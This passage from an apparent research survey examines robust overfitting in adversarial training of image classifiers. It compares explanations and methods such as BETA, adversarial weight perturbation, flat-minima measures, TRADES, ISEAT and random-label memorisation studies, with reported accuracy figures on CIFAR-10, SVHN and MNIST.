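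$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}-2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The term σ/√π appears because the loss compares the true class with its strongest rival, and noise in the shared features always gives one rival an advantage. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features when ε exceeds 0.36 but keeps a class's own feature up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues proved that dropping the shared features makes correct classification under attack less likely, and that label smoothing raises the ε at which training drops them. The model describes only the result of training, so it does not show that a network learns shared features first and discards them later.

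### The loss that the attacker maximises

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that the fault lies in the training objective. The trainer wants fewer errors, but the number of errors gives no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. This is sound for the trainer because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error too. The attacker wants to cause errors, and raising an upper bound on the error need not cause any.

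Suppose an attacker can choose between two outcomes in a problem with ten classes. In the first, the true class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the others get 0.10 each. The classification is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the true class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, which is an error with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome and so fails to cause an error.

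The BETA attack maximises the gap between a wrong class's logit and the true one. It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful perturbation. Training still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed examples, so the attack and the training no longer have exactly opposed objectives. For ten classes, BETA takes about nine times as many gradient computations as PGD with the same number of steps. When used to test nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with thirty steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack.

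The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks trained with ten-step attacks. The last two columns use the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Training attack | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | Self-adjusting PGD, best | Self-adjusting PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

BETA training removes the decline but does not raise the peak, so under the stronger attack it is about as robust as early stopping. The figures for the PGD-trained network also look odd. The self-adjusting attack should be stronger than PGD-10, yet the final network is more accurate under it. Under the same attack, plain adversarial training loses only 1.7 points, far less than the five or six that other groups measured with AutoAttack.

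Robey and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate for the classification error. The work is a chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). One difficulty with this explanation is that the surrogate is just as wrong at a perturbation budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild.

### The data that training produces

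In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) started from the fact that adversarial training uses a different data set at every step, because the attack changes as the network does. They saved the network at several checkpoints and used each one to attack all the training and test images. They then trained a new network from random weights on each altered training set, with no further attack, and tested it on the matching altered test set.

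On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6% for images altered at checkpoint 80 and 23.89% for images altered at checkpoint 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Both increases coincided with the start of robust overfitting. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low. Stronger weight decay reduced both the retraining error and the gap between robust training and test performance.

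PGD uses the correct label to construct each change, on test images as well as training images. The new network could therefore learn to infer the label partly from the change itself, and some of the later rise in error may have occurred only because the label became harder to infer from the changes.

Tian and Mao traced the difficulty to how widely the attack scatters neighbouring points. They called this local dispersion:

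$$\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2$$

Qₜ is the full PGD attack on the network at checkpoint t, and ρ and ρ′ are two random changes within the perturbation budget. Against a linear classifier, the attack pushes every point in the same direction. When the decision boundary is contorted, the attack pushes neighbouring points in different directions, so a training image and a similar test image may end up far apart. Dispersion rose during training, even though the altered images moved closer to the originals on average.

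They also proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss that grows with the square root of the average dispersion. The theorem as stated applies to a single function chosen in advance, but a trained network depends on its training images, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the bound.

### Where the accounts predict different things

Taken literally, the game account predicts that robustness declines only after the learning rate is cut. But Rice and colleagues found that robust error on SVHN began to rise before any cut in runs that started at a low rate. Chengyu Dong and colleagues also saw robust error rise at a fixed rate when they trained for long enough. Cutting the rate therefore seems to be one way of letting the network memorise, and a low rate or many epochs can do the same.

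Chengyu Dong's group also saw overfitting on images that they had attacked only once, before training. This favours Tian and Mao's view that the altered images are themselves hard to generalise from, and is hard to reconcile with any account that requires a continuing contest between trainer and attacker.

The effect of the perturbation budget ε also helps distinguish the accounts. If wrong labels cause robust overfitting, it should keep growing with ε, because larger perturbations make the original labels less accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues found that it peaks near 10/255. The accounts based on shared features, non-effective features and the minimax game all explain this peak, so the peak does not help us choose among those three.

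The direction of the new errors might distinguish the two explanations. If the network stops recognising wheels, it should confuse automobiles more often with classes that have none, such as frogs. If it memorises false associations, the new errors should mirror its earlier training errors, which usually involve similar classes such as cats and dogs. Wang, Li and colleagues measured a correlation that supports the second prediction, but they did not compare it with the first.

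BETA's success fits Robey's explanation, but it also fits the game account, under which a stronger attack such as BETA should reduce overfitting. Training with BETA under increasingly sharp cuts in the learning rate would help distinguish the two. If the choice of loss is the whole cause, robust test accuracy should not decline however sharp the cut. If the balance between attacker and model matters, the decline should return once the cut is sharp enough.

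## The view that the network is not smooth enough

ReBAT prevents the late decline in robust test accuracy by keeping a network's predictions close to those of its own averaged weights, which is a form of smoothing. From 2020 on, several groups found that extra smoothing makes robust overfitting milder. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had argued that smoothing causes robust overfitting because keeping the output nearly constant around every image uses up the network's capacity, which implies that extra smoothing should make it worse.

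"Smooth" refers to four different things in this research:

- **The output around each input.** Adversarial training and the TRADES penalty make it nearly constant within the perturbation budget.
- **The targets.** Soft labels, or another network's predictions, replace one-hot labels.
- **The loss as a function of the weights.** It is smooth, or flat, if small changes to the weights hardly change the adversarial loss.
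- **The activation function**, which each unit applies to its input. Some bend gently and others have a sharp corner.

The capacity argument concerns only the output around each input.

### Softer targets and averaged weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, smoothed the targets and the weights together. They first train two teacher networks, one adversarially and one on unaltered images. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the loss for the final network as a weighted sum of three terms:

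$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KD}\big(f,f_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{KD}\big(f,f_{\mathrm{std}}\big)$$

The first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the adversarial example. The knowledge distillation terms pull the network's predictions towards those of two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained normally. To smooth the weights, Chen's team used stochastic weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights late in training and uses it as the final network.

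Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues gained 0.22 to 2.03 points of robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points of accuracy on unaltered images. In a comparison by Yinpeng Dong's team, this combination raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint but by 8.0 points at the final one.

The recipe is sensitive to its settings. Chengyu Dong and colleagues found that it nearly closed the gap between the best and final checkpoints on CIFAR-10 but left a large gap on SVHN, which they closed by tuning the distillation automatically. They also succeeded with an adversarially trained teacher alone, which suggests that the ordinary teacher and the weight averaging are not essential, although Chen's team had thought they were.

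Averaging the weights seems to do more to raise robustness than to prevent its decline. In the ReBAT experiments, averaging alone raised peak robustness, but robustness still declined afterwards. Yang and colleagues, whose method applies stronger regularisation to less robust images, tested averaging on a Wide ResNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.35% to 53.98% for plain adversarial training and from 53.16% to 54.31% for TRADES, but fell from 50.95% to 48.94% for MART.

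Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, observed that robust networks give smoother and better calibrated outputs, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. When they trained on soft labels derived from the network's own predictions, the loss also became flatter with respect to the weights.

### Shifting the weights during training

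Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which matched MLCAT in the comparison by Yu, Shi and colleagues, directly flattens the loss as a function of the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They first looked at how the adversarial loss changes when the weights move in a random direction, generating new adversarial examples for each shifted network. Earlier studies had reused examples made for the unshifted network, which underestimates the loss, and found no clear pattern.

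With fresh attacks, the loss of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 stayed flat in the weights until robustness peaked at epoch 103, and grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The pattern also appeared on SVHN and CIFAR-100 and with other networks and learning-rate schedules. AWP therefore adds a second attacker, who changes the weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \rho(w+v)$$

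Here ρ is the average adversarial loss, and v_l is the shift in the weights w_l of layer l. The limit on the shift is relative to the size of each layer's weights because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. After PGD has attacked the batch, one gradient step finds the shift, which is at most a fraction γ of the weights' size, typically 0.5%. Training then computes its gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, as MLCAT later did.

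The extra step adds about 8% to the training time. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 for an 18-layer ResNet, in percent.

| Data set | Plain, best | Plain, final | AWP, best | AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |

The gains persist under AutoAttack, though they are smaller for plain adversarial training. On a Wide ResNet, AWP raised accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART.

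The higher peak in robust accuracy is more informative than the smaller decline after it, because it is easy to shrink the decline without raising the peak. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that randomly deleting connections from a ResNet-18 cut the decline from 7.49 points to 1.46, but also lowered the peak from 51.10% to 45.64%.

Flatness is not sufficient for robustness either. Of the methods Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping produced the flattest loss but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks on enough training images. When they raised γ to 2%, the loss became even flatter, but robustness fell on both training and test images. Random weight changes did not help at any size they tested.

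They also offered a theoretical justification, a PAC-Bayes bound on the average error of a network with random noise in its weights. One term of the bound is the rise in error that the noise causes, which AWP keeps small. But for a network with 11 million parameters and noise about as large as AWP's shifts, another term is many times larger than 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

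### Flat minima and robustness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, turned the pictures of flatness into numbers. Their average-case measure is the rise in adversarial loss when the weights move at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta;w+\nu)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta;w)$$

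The random change ν can be up to half the size of each layer's weights. The worst-case measure is based on a search for the most harmful change of up to 0.075% of that size. Lower values mean a flatter loss.

A measure of sharpness must not change when the weights are only rescaled. One common measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), does change. It was 1,990 for the baseline network, and rescaling the weights moved it to 505 or 7,936 without changing the network's robustness. Plots of the loss can also mislead, since the loss of the network trained with AWP looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones.

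Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with low adversarial loss on test images. For worst-case flatness, which AWP optimises, the correlation was only 0.54. The table shows some of these networks, with robust error in percent under AutoAttack.

| Method | Test error, final | Training error, final | Average-case | Worst-case | Test error, early stopping |
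|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6 |

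At the end of training, flatter networks are generally more robust. With early stopping, every method except the extra images has an error rate between 53.0% and 54.6%, and differences this small are within chance because each rate comes from 1,000 test images. Flatness is therefore a much better indicator of how far a network has overfitted than of how robust it could have been at its peak.

Label smoothing is an exception to the pattern, because it roughly halved both measures of sharpness but lowered the final error by only 1.6 points. Stutz's team explained that label smoothing mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers, which lowers the loss without correcting them. Confidence may also explain part of the 0.85 correlation, because a very confident network has both a high loss on the images it gets wrong and a loss that changes quickly when the weights move.

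Theory gives one reason why the adversarial loss might be rough in the weights. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, summarises an analysis by Xiao and colleagues (2022). They call a loss h approximately smooth if, for any input z and any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1,z)-\nabla h(\theta_2,z)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta$$

When η = 0, this is ordinary smoothness, meaning that a tiny change in the weights changes the gradient only a little. A positive η allows the gradient to jump and adds a term proportional to η to the bound on the generalisation gap.

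In a linear classifier, a jump in slope comes from the term −ε‖w‖₁ in the worst-case score. When a weight passes through zero, the attacker reverses the change to the corresponding input value, and the slope of the term with respect to that weight jumps by 2ε. The jump grows with the perturbation budget ε, and so does robust overfitting, up to about 10/255.

### Activation functions that bend gently

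*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) traced part of the gap between training and test accuracy to the activation function. ReLU, the usual choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus, log(1 + e^{βx})/β, rounds off the corner. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so it bends gently when β is small, and it approaches ReLU as β grows.

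Singla's team found that low-curvature activations have a regularising effect, significantly reducing the generalisation gap on both unaltered and attacked images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also links high-curvature activations to larger eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, a sign of a sharper loss.

A smooth activation does not eliminate robust overfitting by itself. Stutz's team tested SiLU, MiSH and GeLU, and all three networks still lost between 4.4 and 6.3 points after their best checkpoint. Their loss was also less flat than the ReLU baseline's, as measured by average-case sharpness.

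### Slopes around unseen images

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) contains evidence that plain adversarial training leaves a network too rough. In every epoch, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images and averaged the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. A large value means that a small change to the image can change the loss a lot. They measured the gradient both where the attack first fooled the network, which is close to the decision boundary, and where the full twenty-step attack ended.

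For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the values jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell. Based on this result and a similar experiment on SVHN, the team claims that a more contorted decision boundary causes the late decline.

The measurement supports a weaker conclusion, because the length of the gradient is a slope, and a linear classifier can have a steep slope and a flat boundary. Doubling all logits also steepens the loss around misclassified images without moving the boundary. Conversely, GAIRAT's networks had some of the smallest input gradients in Kanai's experiments but were far less robust than networks trained with plain adversarial training.

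The first jump also comes just when robustness on new images usually peaks, so a steeper loss does not always mean a worse network. But these are test images, and the capacity argument assumed that adversarial training smooths the network too much.

### Whether smoothing in one place costs smoothness elsewhere

Both claims can be true, because adversarial training requires smoothness only in the boxes around the training images. New images almost always lie outside those boxes, so a network can be flat inside them and steep between them. In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments, an 18-layer network resisted attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images.

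Flattening a network's output around the training images makes some extra steepness between them unavoidable, but not much. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Suppose the output initially changes evenly along the line between them. At a budget of 8/255, flattening it inside the perturbation boxes around both images uses up 0.063 of that distance, so the output must be 1.4 times as steep over the rest. At 16/255, the factor is about 2.5. Most pairs are farther apart and need a smaller increase. The geometry of the boxes therefore does not force a network to become rough around new images at the usual budget of 8/255.

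Whether smoothing uses capacity is harder to tell. In Stutz's results, the methods that nearly removed the decline fit the training images much less well: AWP had a robust training error of 43.1%, compared with 10.7% for plain adversarial training. This could happen because the extra smoothing takes up some of a fixed capacity, or because a regulariser holds back a network that could otherwise fit those images. The capacity argument does fail in its prediction for new images, because the extra smoothing improved robustness on them.

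Evidence from networks with built-in smoothness suggests that capacity is not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never moves farther than the input does. The gap between two logits therefore changes by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so a margin of √2 protects an image against every perturbation of length 1.

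Trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a network of this kind reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at that size, but it did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. These networks were smooth everywhere and had more than enough capacity to fit 50,000 images, yet they still overfitted. Smoothness alone therefore does not guarantee a network's robustness on new images, because its margins must also be in the right places.

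Smoothing a network after training does not reliably repair it either. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies the neural tangent kernel regime, a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks, in which robustness worsens severely when training goes on too long. The paper tests a remedy that adds Gaussian noise to each test input many times, discards the most extreme outputs and combines the rest. This kept the error stable on one-dimensional inputs, even after a million training steps, but performed poorly on high-dimensional synthetic data and on real data.

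The missing experiment would measure input slopes around training and test images in the same run, for networks of several sizes. If limited capacity forces the trade-off, a larger network should stay flat around both sets of images for longer. If the late phase of training is the cause, slopes around test images should rise in networks of every size. The rising Lipschitz estimates of Liu and colleagues do not settle this, because they bound the steepest slope anywhere.

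### Smoothing that adapts to each image

Li and Spratling (2025) found in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* that adversarial training smooths the network unevenly across training images. They define an image's adversarial vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack, L(x + δ) − L(x), which is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute input gradients. Training lowers the total vulnerability over all images, and it can do this by making some images less vulnerable while others become more so. If two images each have a vulnerability of 1.0, an update that changes them to 0.2 and 1.5 lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.7. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut. It can occur even when capacity is not limited, because it still lowers the average loss.

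When an 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, the training images differed steadily more in how vulnerable they were as training went on. At the most robust checkpoint, the attack could fool the network on about 20% of the training images within the budget, and on about 5% with a third of it. About 14% of the images kept their predicted class however far they were pushed in the attack's direction, even when a person could no longer recognise them. The researchers call this "disordered robustness" and take it as a sign that training has over-regularised these images.

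One experiment tested whether the unevenness matters by fine-tuning an adversarially trained network for ten epochs with a penalty on changes in the logits, applied only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The share of training images with a vulnerability of at least 1 fell from 12.38% to 0.14%, and accuracy under fifty-step PGD rose from 51.78% to 55.95%. With AWP, that accuracy was 54.68%, and 5.52% of training images had a vulnerability of at least 1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the penalty grew. The experiment did not apply the same penalty to a random tenth of the images, so some of the gain may come from extra smoothing of any kind.

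Their full method, ISEAT, combines AWP with this penalty on every image:

$$L(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+v)+\lambda\,w_i\,\big\|f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+v)-f(x_i;\theta)\big\|_2^2,\qquad w_i=1-\frac{r_i}{m}$$

Here v is the weight perturbation, m is the batch size and r_i is the image's rank by vulnerability, with 0 for the most vulnerable. In a batch of 128, the weights run from 1 down to 1/128. Only the penalty depends on the rank, so guarded images keep their full classification loss, unlike in GAIRAT.

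Under AutoAttack, ISEAT raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 53.42% to 56.54%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. With an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy under attack rose from 47.48% to 54.04% on SVHN and from 25.12% to 28.17% on CIFAR-100, though on CIFAR-100 accuracy on unaltered images fell by three points. Much of the improvement came from smoothing inputs and weights together, which Li and Spratling credit with a gain of 3.04 points, more than either kind of smoothing gave alone.

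Other methods distribute the smoothing in the opposite way. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) shifts the weights only against images with a small loss. The method reached 58.55% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.54% for AWP. In Li and Spratling's comparison under AutoAttack, it beat AWP by only 0.6 points and trailed ISEAT by almost two.

Ge and colleagues likewise recommended less output smoothing for hard images, whereas Lee's difficulty proportional label smoothing (2026) softens the labels of hard images most. These recommendations conflict less with ISEAT than they seem to, because a hard image is not necessarily vulnerable in Li and Spratling's sense, which measures how much the attack raises the loss. An image whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.4 is hard, but its vulnerability is only 0.4. An image whose loss rises from 0.3 to 1.8 is easier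 but has a vulnerability of 1.5, so ISEAT smooths it more.

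## Whether large networks can fit adversarial training data

The argument from limited capacity assumes that large networks cannot fit adversarial training data, but researchers disagree about whether they can. In the 100-epoch runs of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, no network came close to zero robust training error. Liu and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting to hard examples, write that modern networks have enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly even under attack. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

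### Random labels under attack

The strongest evidence that large networks can fit adversarial training data comes from the memorisation study by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues. They trained WRN-28-10, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout. With the true labels, plain adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack.

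They then replaced every label with a random one, which makes the training set much harder to fit under attack than in ordinary training. With true labels, similar images often share a class, so their boxes can lie in the same region. With random labels, the network has to separate boxes around images that look alike. Plain adversarial training never learned the random labels, but TRADES reached 99.55% robust accuracy on the training images, though only 0.15% on test images.

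The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100, with two other architectures and under an ℓ2 budget. It also appeared on SVHN, although TRADES fell short of 100% there.

The TRADES result shows that this network has enough parameters to give 50,000 boxes arbitrary labels, at least when tested with a ten-step attack. It provides little information about how the network behaves outside those boxes. In ordinary training, *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on new images.

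In experiments by Dong et al., plain adversarial training failed to fit random labels with WRN-28-10 and also with WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate, its schedule or the number of attack steps did not help either. Training converged only with a smaller perturbation budget, succeeding at 1/255 and failing from 2/255 upwards.

### Why plain adversarial training fails on random labels

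Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. Let L(θ) be the loss on an unaltered image for weights θ, and J(θ) the highest loss within the budget ε around it. They assume that moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most K·d. Then for any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|_2\ \le\ \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|_2+2\varepsilon K$$

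The proof bounds the difference between the gradients of J and L at θ₁ and θ₂. The worst altered image lies within ε of the original, so this difference is at most εK at each point, and adding the two bounds gives 2εK.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are almost the same, the first term on the right is close to zero, but 2εK is not. A tiny update can therefore change the gradient abruptly, because the attacker may switch to a very different altered image. The jump of 2ε in a linear classifier when a weight passes through zero is a simple example. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* had proved a similar bound in 2020, under the extra assumption that the ordinary gradient changes smoothly with the weights.

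The theorem allows such jumps but does not prove that they occur. It also does not explain why TRADES succeeds, since TRADES has a similar bound with a different constant, and there is no known way to compare the two constants. The explanation therefore depends on measurements. When Dong's team moved the initial weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient changed abruptly with plain adversarial training and gradually with TRADES. With plain adversarial training, gradients on the same images also changed direction more from one epoch to the next than with TRADES.

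TRADES avoids the problem because its first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which dominates early in training. For about 25 epochs, accuracy on unaltered images rose while robust accuracy did not. The network first memorised the images, then made its output constant around them.

To test this explanation, the team gave plain adversarial training the same kind of start:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta)+\gamma\,J(\theta)$$

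Raising γ gradually from 0 to 1 made training on random labels converge. At γ = 1 the objective is exactly that of plain adversarial training, on the same network and data. A solution therefore existed, but gradient descent had failed to reach it from a random start. This is the clearest case of an optimisation failure that looks like a shortage of capacity.

Random labels exaggerate how hard it is to fit adversarial training data, because with true labels the images of a class pull the weights in a common direction. When Dong's team ran plain adversarial training with 80% random labels, correctly and incorrectly labeled images produced gradients of almost the same size. The correct labels therefore had no advantage, and training failed.

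### Comparing the training set-ups

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained on true labels, on which plain adversarial training converges, so the failure on random labels cannot explain the error they found. The table compares their runs with Dong's runs on true labels.

| Setting | Runs with error left over | Runs with almost no error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Several sizes, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | WRN-28-10 |
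| Epochs | 100, with learning rate cuts at 30 and 60 | Not stated; 200 in the same team's main experiments |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | None |
| Data augmentation | Not stated | None |
| Budget ε | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps of ε/4 | PGD, 10 steps of ε/4 |

The budget and the attack are identical, so they cannot explain the gap. The remaining possible causes are the network, the length of training, weight decay and perhaps augmentation.

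Dong and colleagues varied the regularisers separately, but only for TRADES. The table shows the accuracy of WRN-28-10 under attack, in percent. Augmentation here means random crops and mirror images.

| Regularisation | Training images, true labels | Training images, random labels | Test images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 | 99.55 | 37.47 |
| Weight decay | 99.53 | 99.53 | 38.94 |
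| Dropout | 99.40 | 92.23 | 39.86 |
| Augmentation | 97.03 | 86.10 | 45.37 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28 | 69.62 | 49.16 |

They concluded that regularisers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise adversarial examples. This holds for accuracy on unaltered images, which stayed above 99% in every row, but not for accuracy under attack. Augmentation and weight decay together left 30% of the randomly labelled images unfitted under attack. Augmentation changes each image slightly every time the network sees it, so the network has to fit the allowed perturbations around many more images. The network that fitted the training images most completely was also the least robust on new ones.

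On true labels, the regularisers raised the robust training error from 0.35% to about 3%. If they affect plain adversarial training similarly, regularisation explains only a small part of the gap. However, Dong's weight decay was 0.0002, less than half the 0.0005 that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used.

Network size and training time are therefore the more likely causes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the size but stopped all those runs at 100 epochs. Neither group varied the number of epochs while holding everything else fixed.

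Other experiments fall between the two extremes. Yang and colleagues' figures for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 imply a robust training accuracy of about 93.5%. In the weight-perturbation experiments of Wu, Xia and Wang, an 18-layer ResNet reached 84%. How closely large networks fit adversarial training data thus seems to depend on the training recipe, and part of the disagreement is over how much remaining error counts as a failure to fit.

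### Whether a perfect robust fit exists

A perfect fit is impossible if images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart. The table gives the smallest distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on four data sets. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which is the largest budget at which their boxes don't overlap.

| Data set | Closest training images | Closest test and training image | 2ε in their tests | Largest budget without overlap |
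|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three faulty images, and Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes. At the usual perturbation budgets, a perfect robust fit exists for all four data sets, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. The distances between test and training images are slightly larger than those between training images, so the test sets don't rule out such a fit either.

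These distances don't apply to random labels, which can give different labels to two images of the same class, and such images may be much closer together. TRADES fitted 99.55% of the randomly labelled images, so very few of them can have been close enough to a differently labelled image to conflict at 8/255.

Even when a fit exists, it may also be hard to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. A distance-based classifier would misclassify such an image. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether class distances predict the best training budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest at less than a fifth of the budget that the distances would allow. The paper suggests that high-dimensional data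 may be hard to train on at such large budgets.

### Collapse at large budgets

When the perturbation budget ε is large enough, adversarial training can produce a constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* proves that, for linear classifiers, a constant classifier is the best solution once ε exceeds a certain value.

Suppose each image is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight w. The adversary can change the number by up to ε. If ε is 0.6, the worst-case score for the correct class is 0.4w for positive w, so a larger w lowers the loss. If ε is 1.2, the worst-case score is −0.2w for positive w, and a weight of 1 gives a logistic loss of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a weight of 0. Negative weights also give a higher loss than 0.69, so the loss is lowest when the classifier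 ignores the image.

The proof does not extend to deep networks, but Chen Liu's team, who wrote that paper, saw similar behaviour in them. A network's initial weights are usually small, so training starts close to a constant classifier. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a large adversarial budget led to small gradients, and the weights barely changed. In narrow networks, dead layers can make the collapse to a constant classifier permanent.

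Late in training, the budget's effect on the gradients reversed, and they grew with ε. In ordinary training, the gradient almost vanishes as the network settles into a minimum, but in adversarial training it stayed well above zero, so the weights kept moving without settling. This may explain some of the remaining training error even where training does not collapse.

Dong and colleagues found that neither plain adversarial training nor TRADES came close to 100% robust training accuracy at a perturbation radius of 32/255, even with true labels. At 64/255, plain adversarial training did not converge, while TRADES reached about 50%. They attributed this to unstable gradients. But the perturbation boxes around the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes begin to touch at 27/255, so some error was unavoidable at these larger radii. The smallest distance alone does not determine how many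 pairs overlap, so the share of error that was unavoidable is unknown.

### Changing the starting point

If unavoidable conflicts or a lack of parameters cause the collapse, the starting weights should not matter. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, tested this by training a network at a moderate budget, then continuing from its weights at a larger budget. They also tried starting from a network trained on unaltered images, but this did not help.

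The starting weights made a large difference on MNIST. From a random start, the training loss did not fall at perturbation budgets above about 0.35. A network first trained at 0.3 and then for five more epochs at 0.4 reached 90% accuracy under a 200-step attack at 0.4. A few MNIST images may conflict at 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.369, but the 90% accuracy shows that conflicts did not keep the loss from falling.

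A random start does not always fail at this budget either. Chen Liu's team trained a small network on MNIST with a budget of 0.4 and reached a robust error of 8.58% when the budget was constant, and 6.64% when they raised it gradually from zero. The gradual increase also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. So whether training collapses depends on details of the optimisation unrelated to the size of the network.

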